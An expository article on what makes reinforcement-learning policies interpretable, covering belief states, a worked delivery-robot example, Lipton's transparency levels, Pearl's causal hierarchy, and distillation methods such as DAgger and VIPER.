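# What makes a sequential decision policy interpretable: transparency, separation, counterfactual reasoning and causal justification

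## Policies, and what general accounts of interpretability ask of them

A sequential decision policy is a rule that picks an action at each step of a task, where each action changes the situation at the next step. Such policies steer robots and cars, play board games and, in medical research, set insulin doses. Many are now produced by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its rule to collect more of them. The resulting policy is often a large neural network, and nobody can tell from its parameters why it chose a particular action, such as turning a robot left.

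An interpretable policy is, roughly, one that a person can understand, but researchers use "understand" in at least four senses: reading the policy's rule and working out its action by hand, examining its parts one at a time, asking what would have happened in other circumstances, and tracing an action to its causes and purpose. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) calls the lack of definitions the biggest challenge in the field. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and found no consensus on how to classify them.

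### States, beliefs and value

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the ways the world can be), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function that scores each action in each state. Many authors add a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less the later it comes. "Markov" means that, once the present state is known, earlier history doesn't help predict the next one.

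A policy, written π, maps states to actions. A deterministic policy gives a single action for each state, while a stochastic policy gives probabilities over actions. Running the policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of state, action, reward, next state, and so on until the task ends. The total reward is the return, and value is expected return, for which Saulières gives the two standard forms. The state value V(s) is the expected return if the agent follows π from state s. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s, whether or not π would have chosen it, and follows π afterwards. Action values matter for interpretability because the difference between Q(s, a) and Q(s, a′) is an obvious way to start explaining why the agent did a and not a′.

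Robots rarely see the whole state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent receives only an observation, which depends probabilistically on the hidden state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques for such problems from operations research into artificial intelligence. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) explains that the latest observation holds less information about the future than the entire history of actions and observations, so to act well the agent generally has to base its choices on that history.

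Histories keep growing, but an agent can compress them. The belief state is the agent's set of probabilities for the hidden facts, given everything it has observed. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a), summing over all states s.

The belief update predicts where the action has probably taken the world, weights each possibility by how well it accounts for the observation, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) states the standard result that an optimal policy and its action values depend on the history only through the belief, so the belief keeps everything in the history that matters for the choice. The same paper notes that the exact update becomes intractable when the state space is large or continuous. In such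 settings, deep reinforcement learning often uses a recurrent neural network, whose internal memory must then serve as the belief, although its entries have no labels showing what they represent.

A deployed policy is one in use outside training. Some deployed policies keep learning, but most questions about interpretability presuppose a policy that has stopped learning, so that the rule a person examines stays the same afterwards.

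### A delivery robot

A small invented example illustrates these definitions. A delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a building by one of two routes. The short route runs through a corridor that is blocked with probability 0.3. The robot scores +10 on this route if the corridor is clear and −10 if it is blocked. The long route is always open but drains the battery, so the robot scores +4 if it starts with a high battery and −9 if it starts with a low one. The robot can observe its battery level but not the state of the corridor. For that it has only a sensor, which reads "blocked" with probability 0.9 if the corridor is blocked and 0.2 if it is clear. The first reading does not affect the score. The robot may take a second, which lowers its score by 0.5, and the errors of the two readings are independent.

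In 100 hypothetical deliveries, the corridor is blocked on 30, and the sensor reads "blocked" on 27 of those. The corridor is clear on the other 70, and the sensor wrongly reads "blocked" on 14 of those. So 27 of the 41 "blocked" readings are correct, and a single "blocked" reading raises the robot's belief that the corridor is blocked from 0.3 to 27/41, or about 0.66. A single "clear" reading lowers that belief from 0.3 to 3/59, or about 0.05.

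If b is the believed probability that the corridor is blocked, the short route has an expected score of 10(1 − b) − 10b, or 10 − 20b. With a high battery, this falls below the long route's +4 once b passes 0.3. With a low battery, the long route scores so poorly that the short route is better until b reaches 0.95. These two thresholds and the penalty for a second reading determine the best policy.

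| What the robot has observed | Belief that the corridor is blocked | Short route | Long route | Read again | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clear", high battery | 0.05 | 8.98 | 4 | 8.48 | go short |
| "clear", low battery | 0.05 | 8.98 | −9 | 8.48 | go short |
| "blocked", low battery | 0.66 | −3.17 | −9 | −3.67 | go short |
| "blocked", high battery | 0.66 | −3.17 | 4 | 4.22 | read again |
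| "blocked" then "clear", high battery | 0.19 | 6.12 | 4 | – | go short |
| "blocked" twice, high battery | 0.90 | −7.93 | 4 | – | go long |

(The last two rows leave out the 0.5 that the robot has already paid.)

The figure of 4.22 comes from looking one step ahead. After one "blocked" reading, the second will be "clear" with probability 0.339. The belief then drops to 0.19, and the short route becomes worth 6.12. With probability 0.661 the second reading is also "blocked", and the robot takes the long route for 4. The average is 0.339 × 6.12 + 0.661 × 4, or 4.72. Subtracting the 0.5 penalty for taking the reading leaves 4.22, compared with 4 for taking the long route immediately. With a low battery, the second reading isn't worth taking, because even two "blocked" readings raise the belief only to 0.90, below the 0.95 at which the robot would change its route.

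The problem resembles the tiger problem, a standard exercise that *POMDP Tutorial* describes. A tiger sits behind the left or the right door, and listening indicates the correct side with probability 0.85. The robot problem adds a battery. When the battery is low, the robot drives into a corridor that it believes is blocked with probability 0.66. This is the better of two bad options, but an onlooker could easily conclude that the sensor is broken or that the robot ignores it.

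### How a sequence of decisions differs from a single prediction

Most work on explaining artificial intelligence developed around single predictions, such as assigning a label to an image. In *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, the report of a 2024 research seminar, Baier, Keane and colleagues define sequential decision making as an agent "making a series of related decisions over time", in which earlier decisions, current observations and projected futures can all influence each choice. This difference has three consequences for interpretability.

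*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, defines sequential decision-making by the fact that an action affects both the immediate reward and the situations that follow, and through them, all later rewards. If designers overlook this, a model that predicts accurately can be dangerous as the basis of a policy. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells a well-known case in which a model predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat would have withdrawn the care that lowered their risk.

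The reasons for an action also lie partly in the future. When the robot takes a second reading, it loses 0.5 and the parcel does not move. The justification is what the policy would do next under each result, not anything in the present input. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that receives its positive reward only on arrival, so the reason for every turn on the way is that it helps the car reach its destination. Participants in the seminar that Baier and colleagues report drew a related distinction between a backward view, which traces an event to the decisions that led to it, and a forward view, which concerns the sequence the agent anticipates.

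Errors accumulate, too. Suppose an engineer trains a simpler policy to imitate a complex one, known as distillation, and the copy chooses the same action at 99% of steps. That would be excellent agreement for a classifier, but if the errors are independent, the copy reproduces a whole 100-step trajectory with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Each error can also lead the copy into states that the original would never have visited, where nobody has measured how well the two agree.

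This widens the choice of what to explain. Saulières sorts methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular stretch of interaction, or one action in one situation. The reinforcement learning group at the seminar classified explanations by how many states they cover and how long a time. An explanation of why the robot bought a reading this morning covers a single situation but extends to later steps. The two thresholds, 0.3 and 0.95, cover every belief but only the final choice between the two routes. Rudin and colleagues concluded that interpretability is generally harder in reinforcement learning than in ordinary prediction. In 2021 they knew of no general method for deep reinforcement learning that both performed well and made an agent's actions or intent transparent.

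### Lipton's vocabulary and its critics

Most of the terms that researchers now apply to policies come from older work on prediction. Lipton, whose paper is the usual starting point, argues that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas, and that anyone who calls a model interpretable should give a specific definition. Lipton wrote about supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and deliberately left out reinforcement learning.

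The main distinction is between transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which extracts further information from a finished model but may not show how it works. Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency.

*Simulatability* concerns the model as a whole. In Lipton's account, a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. This requirement can limit the size of the model or the number of steps behind a single output. A decision tree may have thousands of nodes while any one decision passes through only ten, so a person could follow each decision and still be unable to hold the whole tree in mind. Lipton concluded that no class of model is inherently interpretable, because a deep enough tree or a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact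 neural network.

*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a tree is labelled "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warned that such explanations can mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age or weak immunity.

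*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for instance whether someone can prove that it converges to a unique solution. It matters least for a policy that has stopped learning.

Post-hoc explanations include verbal accounts, visualisations, comparisons with similar cases and simple models that mimic a complex one near a single input. They require no change to the model, but they may be plausible and false. In one of Lipton's examples, from reinforcement learning, researchers trained one model to play a game and another to describe its strategy, using explanations from human players as the target. The second model learns to produce the explanation a person would have given, which may not be the reason the agent acted. Lipton adds that people are interpretable in this post-hoc sense at most, since they may decide by one process and explain by another.

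Later authors have kept Lipton's three levels but have not agreed on how they relate. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, 2019) treats them as nested, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That does not follow from Lipton's definitions. A person can simulate a linear model perfectly by multiplying five inputs by five weights and adding the results, without knowing what any input stands for. Lipton uses heavily engineered inputs as an example of how a linear model loses decomposability. The nested reading matters for policies because it suggests that making a policy short enough to follow also makes its parts meaningful. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's three levels and calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.

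Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this vocabulary to policies. They reserve "interpretability" for a passive quality of the model itself and use "explainability" for an active, usually post-hoc operation that relies on some outside method or stand-in. By that usage the robot's table is interpretable, while a heat map laid over a neural network's camera image is an attempt at explainability. They also found it unhelpful to ask whether a reinforcement learning system as a whole is simulatable, since hardly any practical system would pass. They put the question to three components instead:

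- the inputs, such as objects and their relations in place of raw pixels;
- the models of how the world changes and of what the agent should prefer;
- the decision-making itself, meaning the policy or the value function.

Each component can meet a different standard. A policy might have uninterpretable inputs but a simulatable decision rule, or the reverse. The scheme is useful because it shows which component is uninterpretable. For the robot, the inputs are two sensor words and a battery level, the model of the world is the list of probabilities and scores, and the decision rule is the table. If a camera and a neural network replaced the sensor, the inputs would no longer be readable, but the model of the world and the decision rule still would be.

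Rudin and colleagues go further in giving up on a single definition. They define an interpretable model as one that obeys domain-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. Formally, training minimises the average error plus C times a penalty for being hard to interpret, where C sets how much accuracy to give up for a lower penalty. The penalty might count the nodes of a tree, or require that risk never falls as dose rises. They suggest that trying to list every such penalty would be as futile as trying to list every performance measure. This is sensible for a practitioner with one problem to solve, but it leaves open what two interpretable policies have in common. As a result, Kohler and colleagues note, the field has no tools for comparing policies of different kinds, such as a tree and a program.

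### What explanations are for, and what people ask

The definitions so far describe properties of models. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) instead define a system as interpretable to the extent that it can be explained to people in terms they understand. They argue that the need for interpretability arises from incompleteness in how designers have formulated the problem, which they distinguish from uncertainty. The robot's 0.3 chance of a blocked corridor is uncertainty, and the model can account for it arithmetically. But suppose the −10 for a blocked corridor leaves out the delay to a person in a wheelchair whom a stuck robot would hold up. No calculation inside the model will expose that omission, but someone who understands why the robot keeps driving into the corridor might notice it.

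Because understanding belongs to people, Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how directly people take part:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts real users to work on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system's help.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses people, often lay volunteers, on a simplified task. In a forward simulation test they see an explanation and an input and have to predict the output. In a counterfactual simulation test they see the output as well, and have to say what change to the input would produce a different one.
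- *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no people. It relies on a formal proxy, such as the depth of a tree.

Proxies for interpretability take little effort to use, but they suit only classes of model that someone has already validated with people. Relying on them for policies is therefore precarious. Kohler and colleagues observe that researchers in general machine learning have tried to measure simulatability as the time a person takes to compute a model's output, but that nobody had done similar work specifically for reinforcement learning tasks.

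Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on the older question of what kind of explanation satisfies people. The most influential finding is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why P happened rather than Q, and often leave Q, the foil, unstated. The answer to "Why did the robot read again?" therefore depends on what the person expected. If they expected the robot to go long, the answer is that a second reading raised the expected score from 4 to 4.22. If they expected it to go short, the answer is that after one "blocked" reading the short route had an expected score of −3.17. Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable AI*, cite the argument that contrastive questions can be easier to answer completely, because the explainer needs to know only the difference between the two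 cases, not every cause of the event.

Miller also reports that people select one or two causes from a great many, with certain biases, and that explanation is social, in that the explainer fits it to what the listener already believes. He further finds that referring to probabilities is less persuasive than referring to causes. This last finding is a problem for the robot, because its reasons are almost entirely probabilities. "My belief was 0.66" is accurate but doesn't help most listeners understand the choice. "The sensor sometimes reports an obstacle that is not there, and checking took little effort" names causes and is probably closer to what Miller has in mind, but it omits the numbers that determined the choice.

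Miller also takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett a distinction between two senses of "why": "how come?", which is about the process that led to an event, and "what for?", which is about its purpose. Planets are round for no purpose, whereas ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them to be. Both questions apply to an agent's action. The robot read its sensor again because the sensor had read "blocked" while the battery was high, and it did so to find out whether the short route was open after all.

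### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Causal and counterfactual claims require more than ordinary probabilities. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels. Association questions concern what one observation indicates about another, such as what a symptom suggests about a disease. They are typically expressed as P(y | x), the probability of y given that someone has observed x. Intervention questions concern what an action would bring about, such as whether aspirin will cure a headache. They are expressed as P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone sets x from outside. Counterfactual questions concern a case that has already happened, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache. They are expressed as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have occurred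 under x, given that x′ and y′ in fact occurred. In general, information from a lower level cannot answer a question at a higher one.

The structural causal model covers all three levels. As defined in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026), it has four parts: background variables, which are determined by factors outside the model; the variables of interest; a function for each variable of interest that determines its value from its causes and the background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. An intervention replaces one variable's function with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged.

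Park and Lee work through a clinic example in which the levels lead to opposing recommendations. The background variable is a patient's age, scaled to be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which the analyst cannot see. Doctors give treatment 0 to patients with an age value of 0.8 or above and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient recovers under treatment 0 if the age value is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 if it is below 0.4 − η, where η is a small positive number, set here to 0.1.

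- *Association.* Of the patients who received treatment 1, 37.5% recovered. Of those who received treatment 0, none did. Treatment 1 looks far better.
- *Intervention.* If the clinic gave everyone treatment 1, 30% would recover; if it gave everyone treatment 0, 40% would. Treatment 0 is better, and looked worse only because doctors reserved it for the oldest.
- *Counterfactual.* Consider a patient who received treatment 1 and did not recover. The age value must lie between 0.3 and 0.8. Under treatment 0 this patient would have recovered if it lay below 0.4, which has a probability of 0.1/0.5, or 20%.

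A trial would establish the 30% and the 40%, but the 20% comes from the equations, because nobody can go back and give the same patient the other treatment. According to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), questions about interventions typically concern the future, while counterfactual questions concern events that have already occurred.

The difference between seeing and doing also applies to the robot. When its battery is high, the robot takes the long route only after two "blocked" readings, so the corridor is blocked on 90% of the deliveries where it takes that route. If an engineer forces the robot to take the long route on every delivery, the corridor is blocked on 30% of them. Someone who studied only the logs might think that taking the long route affects whether the corridor is blocked.

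Reinforcement learning agents act and observe what follows, so Pearl's claim that machine learning systems operate almost entirely at the level of association is too strong for them. Pearl allows that planning systems gain knowledge of interventions by exercising their actions, and Park and Lee's table of the three levels lists multi-armed bandits, the simplest problems of learning by trial, under intervention. Such experience still covers only the actions the agent has tried, in the environment where it tried them, and it does not settle what would have happened on one particular delivery if the agent had acted differently. Miller connects the levels to the questions people ask of a system: "what" questions require association, "how" and "what if" questions require intervention, and "why" questions require counterfactuals. If Miller is right, explaining why a policy did something, which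 is the most ordinary request people make of it, requires the most causal knowledge.

### Four demands on a policy

These accounts yield four demands that someone can place on a policy.

- *Transparency*, in a narrower sense than Lipton's, is the demand that a person can read the policy and work out its action by hand; simulatability is its usual measure.
- *Separation* is the demand that perception, beliefs, goals and the choice rule form distinct parts, each of which a person can examine and test alone.
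- *Counterfactual reasoning* is the demand that the policy, together with some model of its surroundings, supports answers about what would have happened in the same case had something been different.
- *Causal justification* is the demand for an account of an action that names what caused the choice and what the action was expected to bring about.

Some authors have proposed a single definition to cover transparency, separation, counterfactual reasoning and causal justification, but none has become standard. Transparency can be defined using Lipton's simulatability, counterfactual reasoning using Pearl's third level, and causal justification using the philosophy of explanation that Miller surveys. Separation has no settled definition. Lipton's decomposability comes closest, but it requires every input and parameter to be intelligible, and a policy could have distinct perception and planning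 modules without any intelligible parameters. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) equates decomposability with interpretability "on a modular level". Rudin and colleagues list decomposability into sub-models and the disentanglement of kinds of information as two different constraints, and Glanois and colleagues speak of disentangling underlying factors. Other researchers build a concept bottleneck, a layer of named, human-readable variables through which all information must pass before the policy chooses an action.

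Modularity concerns where the boundaries between a policy's parts lie, while disentanglement concerns whether each internal quantity tracks one thing, and a bottleneck concerns whether any information can bypass the named variables. Even if a bottleneck's variables are perfectly clearly labelled, the rule that uses them to choose actions can be one that nobody understands.

Even the robot's policy can meet one of these demands and fall far short of another. The first and last columns of the table alone form a six-line rule that anyone can follow by hand, which makes it as transparent as a policy can be. But the rule leaves out the belief, the scores and the cost of reading, so a person who had only the rule could not tell whether the robot drives into a probably blocked corridor because it misjudges the corridor or because it has no better option.

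## Transparency: reading and simulating the policy

The robot's six-line rule is short enough to rewrite as a decision tree, a series of tests in which each answer leads either to another test or to an action:

1. Is the latest reading "clear"? If so, go short.
2. If not, is the battery low? If so, go short.
3. If not, has the robot already taken a second reading? If so, go long. If not, read again.

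The tree gives the same action as the table in every situation the robot can reach. It has three tests and four leaves (the points where a path ends in an action).

A person can simulate this tree in two senses, which are the two subtypes of simulatability that Lipton suggested. The first is computing one action by hand, which takes at most three questions, and only one if the latest reading is "clear". The second is reading the whole policy, which means taking in all three tests and all four leaves. Reading a large tree can take much more work than computing one action from it, but for a tree this small the difference is slight.

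The two senses also serve different purposes. After an accident, an investigator who can compute one action can check whether the robot followed its rule. Showing that the robot will never do something requires reading the whole policy. In the small tree, a reader can see that the robot never takes the long route on a low battery, because only one leaf chooses that route and the robot reaches it only when the battery is not low. Current work often merges the two senses. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* requires that a person can inspect the entire model at once and calculate its output, and it limits the depth of trees to ensure this. A depth limit of ten caps the tests needed to compute an action at ten, but it allows up to 1,024 leaves to read.

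### Classes of policy

Researchers who want a readable policy mostly choose among trees, oblique trees, linear rules and programs, and usually compare these with small neural networks. The table gives the robot's policy in each form. The variable r is 1 if the latest reading is "blocked", h is 1 if the battery is high, and m is 1 if the robot has already taken a second reading. Otherwise each is 0.

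| Class | The robot's policy | Work for one action |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | The three questions above | 1 to 3 tests |
| Oblique tree | Is r + h above 1.5? If not, go short. If so, is m equal to 1? If so, go long; if not, read again. | 1 or 2 tests, one of them on a sum |
| Linear rule | Score "go short" 0, "read again" r + h − m − 1.5, and "go long" r + h + m − 2.5. Take the highest. | 2 sums and a comparison, every time |
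| Program | If r and h are both 1, go long when m is 1 and read again when it is 0. In all other cases go short. | 1 to 3 tests |
| Small network | Compute u = max(0, r + h − 1). Score "go short" 0, "read again" u − m − 0.5, and "go long" u + m − 1.5. Take the highest. | 3 sums and a comparison, every time |

All five produce identical actions, so no test of the robot's behaviour could distinguish them. Transparency is a property of how the policy is written.

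An ordinary decision tree tests one variable at a time, while an oblique tree can test a combination. Oblique tests suit control tasks because the right action often depends on a relation between variables, such as whether a paddle is to the left of the ball. The boundary between "left" and "not left" is slanted when the two positions are plotted against each other, so an ordinary tree has to approximate it with many small steps. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, which turns neural networks into oblique trees and then into Python code. It restricts each test to one variable or the difference between two, which is usually a distance. On the Atari games in the paper, single-variable trees did not come close to the networks' scores, even with many nodes.

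A linear rule multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results. It can be very short, but every action uses all of it, so computing one action takes about as much effort as reading the whole policy. A neural network also uses all its weights for every action. In the table's network, the hidden quantity u equals 1 exactly when the sensor reads "blocked" and the battery is high, but only because someone chose the weights by hand. Training would usually spread that condition over several hidden units, with weights such as 0.37 and no labels to show what each unit contributes. Programs can do more than trees because they may contain loops and named subroutines, and a few lines can describe a great deal of computation.

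We therefore can't tell much about how readable a policy is from its class. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, proved that any maze with k box-shaped obstacles in d dimensions has an optimal policy in the form of an oblique tree with a depth of order log k + 2^d. For a flat maze, they extend the edges of every obstacle into lines that cut the maze into rectangles. The tree finds the agent's rectangle by binary search and then picks the best corner to head for. With 100 obstacles, there are up to 201 lines in each direction, counting one for the goal, so it takes about eight tests per direction to find the rectangle and about twenty in total to choose an action. But the tree needs at least one leaf for each rectangle, and there can be 202 × 202, or roughly 40,000. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025),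 in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, object that Mansour and colleagues never show that such trees are interpretable. That objection holds if interpretability means being able to read the whole policy, because the tree can have so many leaves, but not if it means being able to compute one action.

### Distillation step by step

Most readable policies begin as neural networks, because networks are easier to train. An engineer first trains a network by reinforcement learning and then distils it by training a simpler policy (the student) to imitate the network (the teacher).

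The simplest method is behaviour cloning. The teacher performs the task while a program records each state and the teacher's action, and the engineer then fits the student to predict the action from the state, as in classification. The student learns only from states the teacher visits, so a mistake can lead it to unfamiliar states where it is more likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on the extra cost. If each step costs at most 1 and the student errs with probability ε on the teacher's states, the student's expected cost over T steps exceeds the teacher's by at most T²ε. For a 50-step task and a 2% error rate, T²ε is 50, which is the largest total cost possible, so the bound guarantees nothing. In some problems, the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

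Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The teacher performs the task, and the engineer fits a first student to the recorded states and actions.
2. The student performs the task. In every state it visits, the program records what the teacher would have done.
3. The engineer adds these records to all the earlier ones and fits a new student to the whole collection.
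4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the engineer keeps the student that does best in validation.

The student now learns from the states that its own mistakes lead to. If ε is its error rate on those states, the extra cost grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over right after it. When the teacher can recover quickly, u is small. If u is 1, the extra cost in the 50-step example is about 1 instead of 50. But if one wrong action can ruin every later step, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for behaviour cloning.

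Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address such critical states with Q-DAgger. DAgger treats all mistakes alike, even though the teacher's action values indicate what each would cost. Q-DAgger weights each state by

V(s) − min Q(s, a), taking the minimum over all actions a,

which is the value of following the teacher minus the value of the worst available action. If every action is about equally good, the weight is close to zero and the student can afford to be wrong.

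In the robot's table, the best action after a "clear" reading with a low battery is worth 8.98 and the worst −9, so the weight is 17.98. After "blocked" and then "clear" with a high battery, the two routes are worth 6.12 and 4, so the weight is only 2.12. Q-DAgger therefore makes an error in the low-battery state count more than eight times as much. However, the weight is the same whichever mistake the student makes, because it is based on the worst action. After one "blocked" reading with a high battery, a student that goes long instead of reading again loses 0.22, and one that goes short loses 7.39, but Q-DAgger gives both errors a weight of 7.39.

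Bastani and colleagues' version for trees, called VIPER, resamples the recorded states in proportion to their weights and passes them to a standard tree-fitting program. They tested it on the Atari game Pong, replacing the screen image with seven numbers that describe the positions and motion of the ball and paddle. A VIPER tree with 769 nodes scored a perfect 21, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes. For a score of 20, VIPER's tree had 127 nodes and DAgger's had 3,459.

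Later evidence on the weighting is mixed. Using INTERPRETER, Kohler and colleagues found that Q-DAgger and DAgger trees of equal size performed about equally well on Pong. They suggest several possible reasons, including poorly estimated action values in the teacher and the use of oblique tests. In the 2025 experiments by Kohler and colleagues, Q-DAgger produced better students than DAgger on Atari games. Its benefit probably depends on how accurate the teacher's action values are. Q-DAgger also applies in fewer settings than DAgger, because it must find the worst action in a finite list and needs a teacher that supplies action values or a substitute for them.

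These methods all look for a small policy that resembles the teacher, rather than the best small policy. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but still do not achieve the best possible combination of size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that if no tree approximates the teacher well, the resulting tree performs poorly. Imitation would not find a tree that solves the task by a different strategy, even if one exists.

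*Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) proves a related result for a simpler problem, in which a firm decides once which customers should receive a promotion. A one-sentence rule earns more if the firm learns it directly from the data than if it simplifies a black box. In data from a trial with 176,961 households, the best three-clause sentence earned 7.5%, or 23 cents per customer, less than the best black box. Direct learning is harder in sequential tasks. When Bastani and colleagues trained trees directly to balance a pole on a cart, the score reached only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 attempts, whereas VIPER extracted a three-node tree with a perfect score.

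### Replacing the network or explaining it

The engineer can deploy the student in place of the network, or keep the network deployed and use the student to explain what the network does. A student may suit only one of these uses.

If the engineer deploys the student, anyone who reads it is reading the rule that determines the system's actions. Zhang calls this completeness, meaning that the explanation is identical to the policy that the firm implements. Disagreements with the old network no longer make the explanation false, so the student can be judged on its performance. If the network remains deployed, the explanation describes an action that the system did not take whenever the student and the network disagree. Whether the explanation is worth having then depends on its fidelity, which is how closely the student matches the deployed policy.

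Small error rates add up here, as they did in the earlier 100-step example. With a fidelity of 98% per step and independent errors, only about 36% of 50-step episodes are free of disagreement. In practice, errors are seldom independent and tend to cluster in unusual situations. More episodes are then free of disagreement, but the explanation is least reliable where people most want one. If the network still controls the system, fidelity should be measured on the states the network reaches, because the student's errors do not affect where the system goes next. A deployed student has to be tested on the states that it reaches itself.

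Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which the student policy that agrees more with its teacher performs worse. The states lie in a row, and the teacher follows the best policy, which is to walk left and turn off at one state to collect a large reward. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at that turn, so it earns nothing. Another student always walks right and disagrees almost everywhere, but it earns nearly as much as the teacher from a different reward at the other end. This second student is the better replacement for the teacher, even though the first describes the teacher's policy more faithfully.

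*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) provides a less artificial case. In LunarLander, a simulated task of landing a spacecraft, their tree scored 233 on average and the network it imitated scored 149. They suggest that the network may have been overfitted. An engineer would be right to deploy the tree, but the scores are too far apart for the tree to be a close description of the network. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the network scored higher, with 8,898 to the tree's 5,023.

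### Measuring readability by machine

Experiments with human readers are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues (2025) ask how far measurements on a computer can replace them. They use a separate proxy for each sense of simulatability. Inference time, the seconds a policy takes to produce one action, is the proxy for the effort of computing an action by hand, and policy size in bytes is the proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

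The teachers were networks that others had trained and published. The students came from 15 classes: linear rules, four sizes of network, five sizes of ordinary tree and five sizes of oblique tree. Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000 policies using behaviour cloning, DAgger and Q-DAgger with varying amounts of data. About 35,000 were for small control problems, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games, where the policies received a list of objects instead of the screen image.

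Before measuring the policies, the team "unfolded" each one, rewriting it in plain Python with every operation written out in sequence. For example, a linear policy for MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, is normally a single call to a library function. Unfolded, it becomes three formulas, one per action, such as 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575, followed by comparisons to find the largest result. Without unfolding, policies of the same class received almost the same measurements however many parameters they had. This contradicts earlier user studies, in which a tree's size affected how easily people understood it.

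DAgger did better than behaviour cloning, as the theory predicts. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the teacher's score, the students averaged roughly 0.8 to 0.9 on the small control problems, but no more than about 0.33 on the simulated robots and 0.2 on Atari. These averages include the smallest students, so they understate the best students' scores.

Trees did best on inference time, because a tree runs only one of its paths for each action. Small networks could do better on size, because a tree's size includes every branch. Which class is more interpretable therefore depends on whether simulatability is judged by inference time or by size. No class offered the best balance of readability and reward across tasks. The best compromise was a network in LunarLander and a tree in Pong, while none of the distilled policies solved Seaquest. More readable policies sometimes earned more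 reward than less readable ones.

These results undermine the common assumption that trees are interpretable and networks are not, but they do not establish that the proxies reflect human understanding. Kohler and colleagues ran no new experiment with readers and relied on agreement with earlier experiments. They ran everything in one language on the same kind of processor because, as they acknowledge, the measurements depend on the programming language, software and hardware. They also concede that network students may have an advantage, since they often belong to the same class as their teacher.

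A processor multiplies −30.830 by a velocity almost as quickly as it compares two numbers, but a person finds the comparison far easier, so processing time can understate the difference in difficulty for a reader. Unfolding can also make a program with loops look harder to read than it is. If a program applies the same two lines to each of 50 obstacles, the unfolded version has 100 lines, although a reader needs only the original two.

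### The cost of verification

Readable policies are also useful for formal verification, which gives a third proxy. Formal verification is a computer proof that a policy has some property in every state of a given set, not just in the states tested. Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly for this purpose. For their Pong tree, they calculated how far a state could change before the chosen action changed, which took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. For a neural network, the verification tool Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

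Kohler and colleagues (2025) object that this comparison uses different software for trees and networks, so it cannot isolate the effect of the policy. A second measurement by Bastani and colleagues avoids this problem by applying the same method to two trees. It took under 3 seconds per state on the 769-node VIPER tree and 36 to 40 seconds on the 7,967-node DAgger tree. In Kohler and colleagues' experiments, too, policies that scored as more interpretable were easier to verify.

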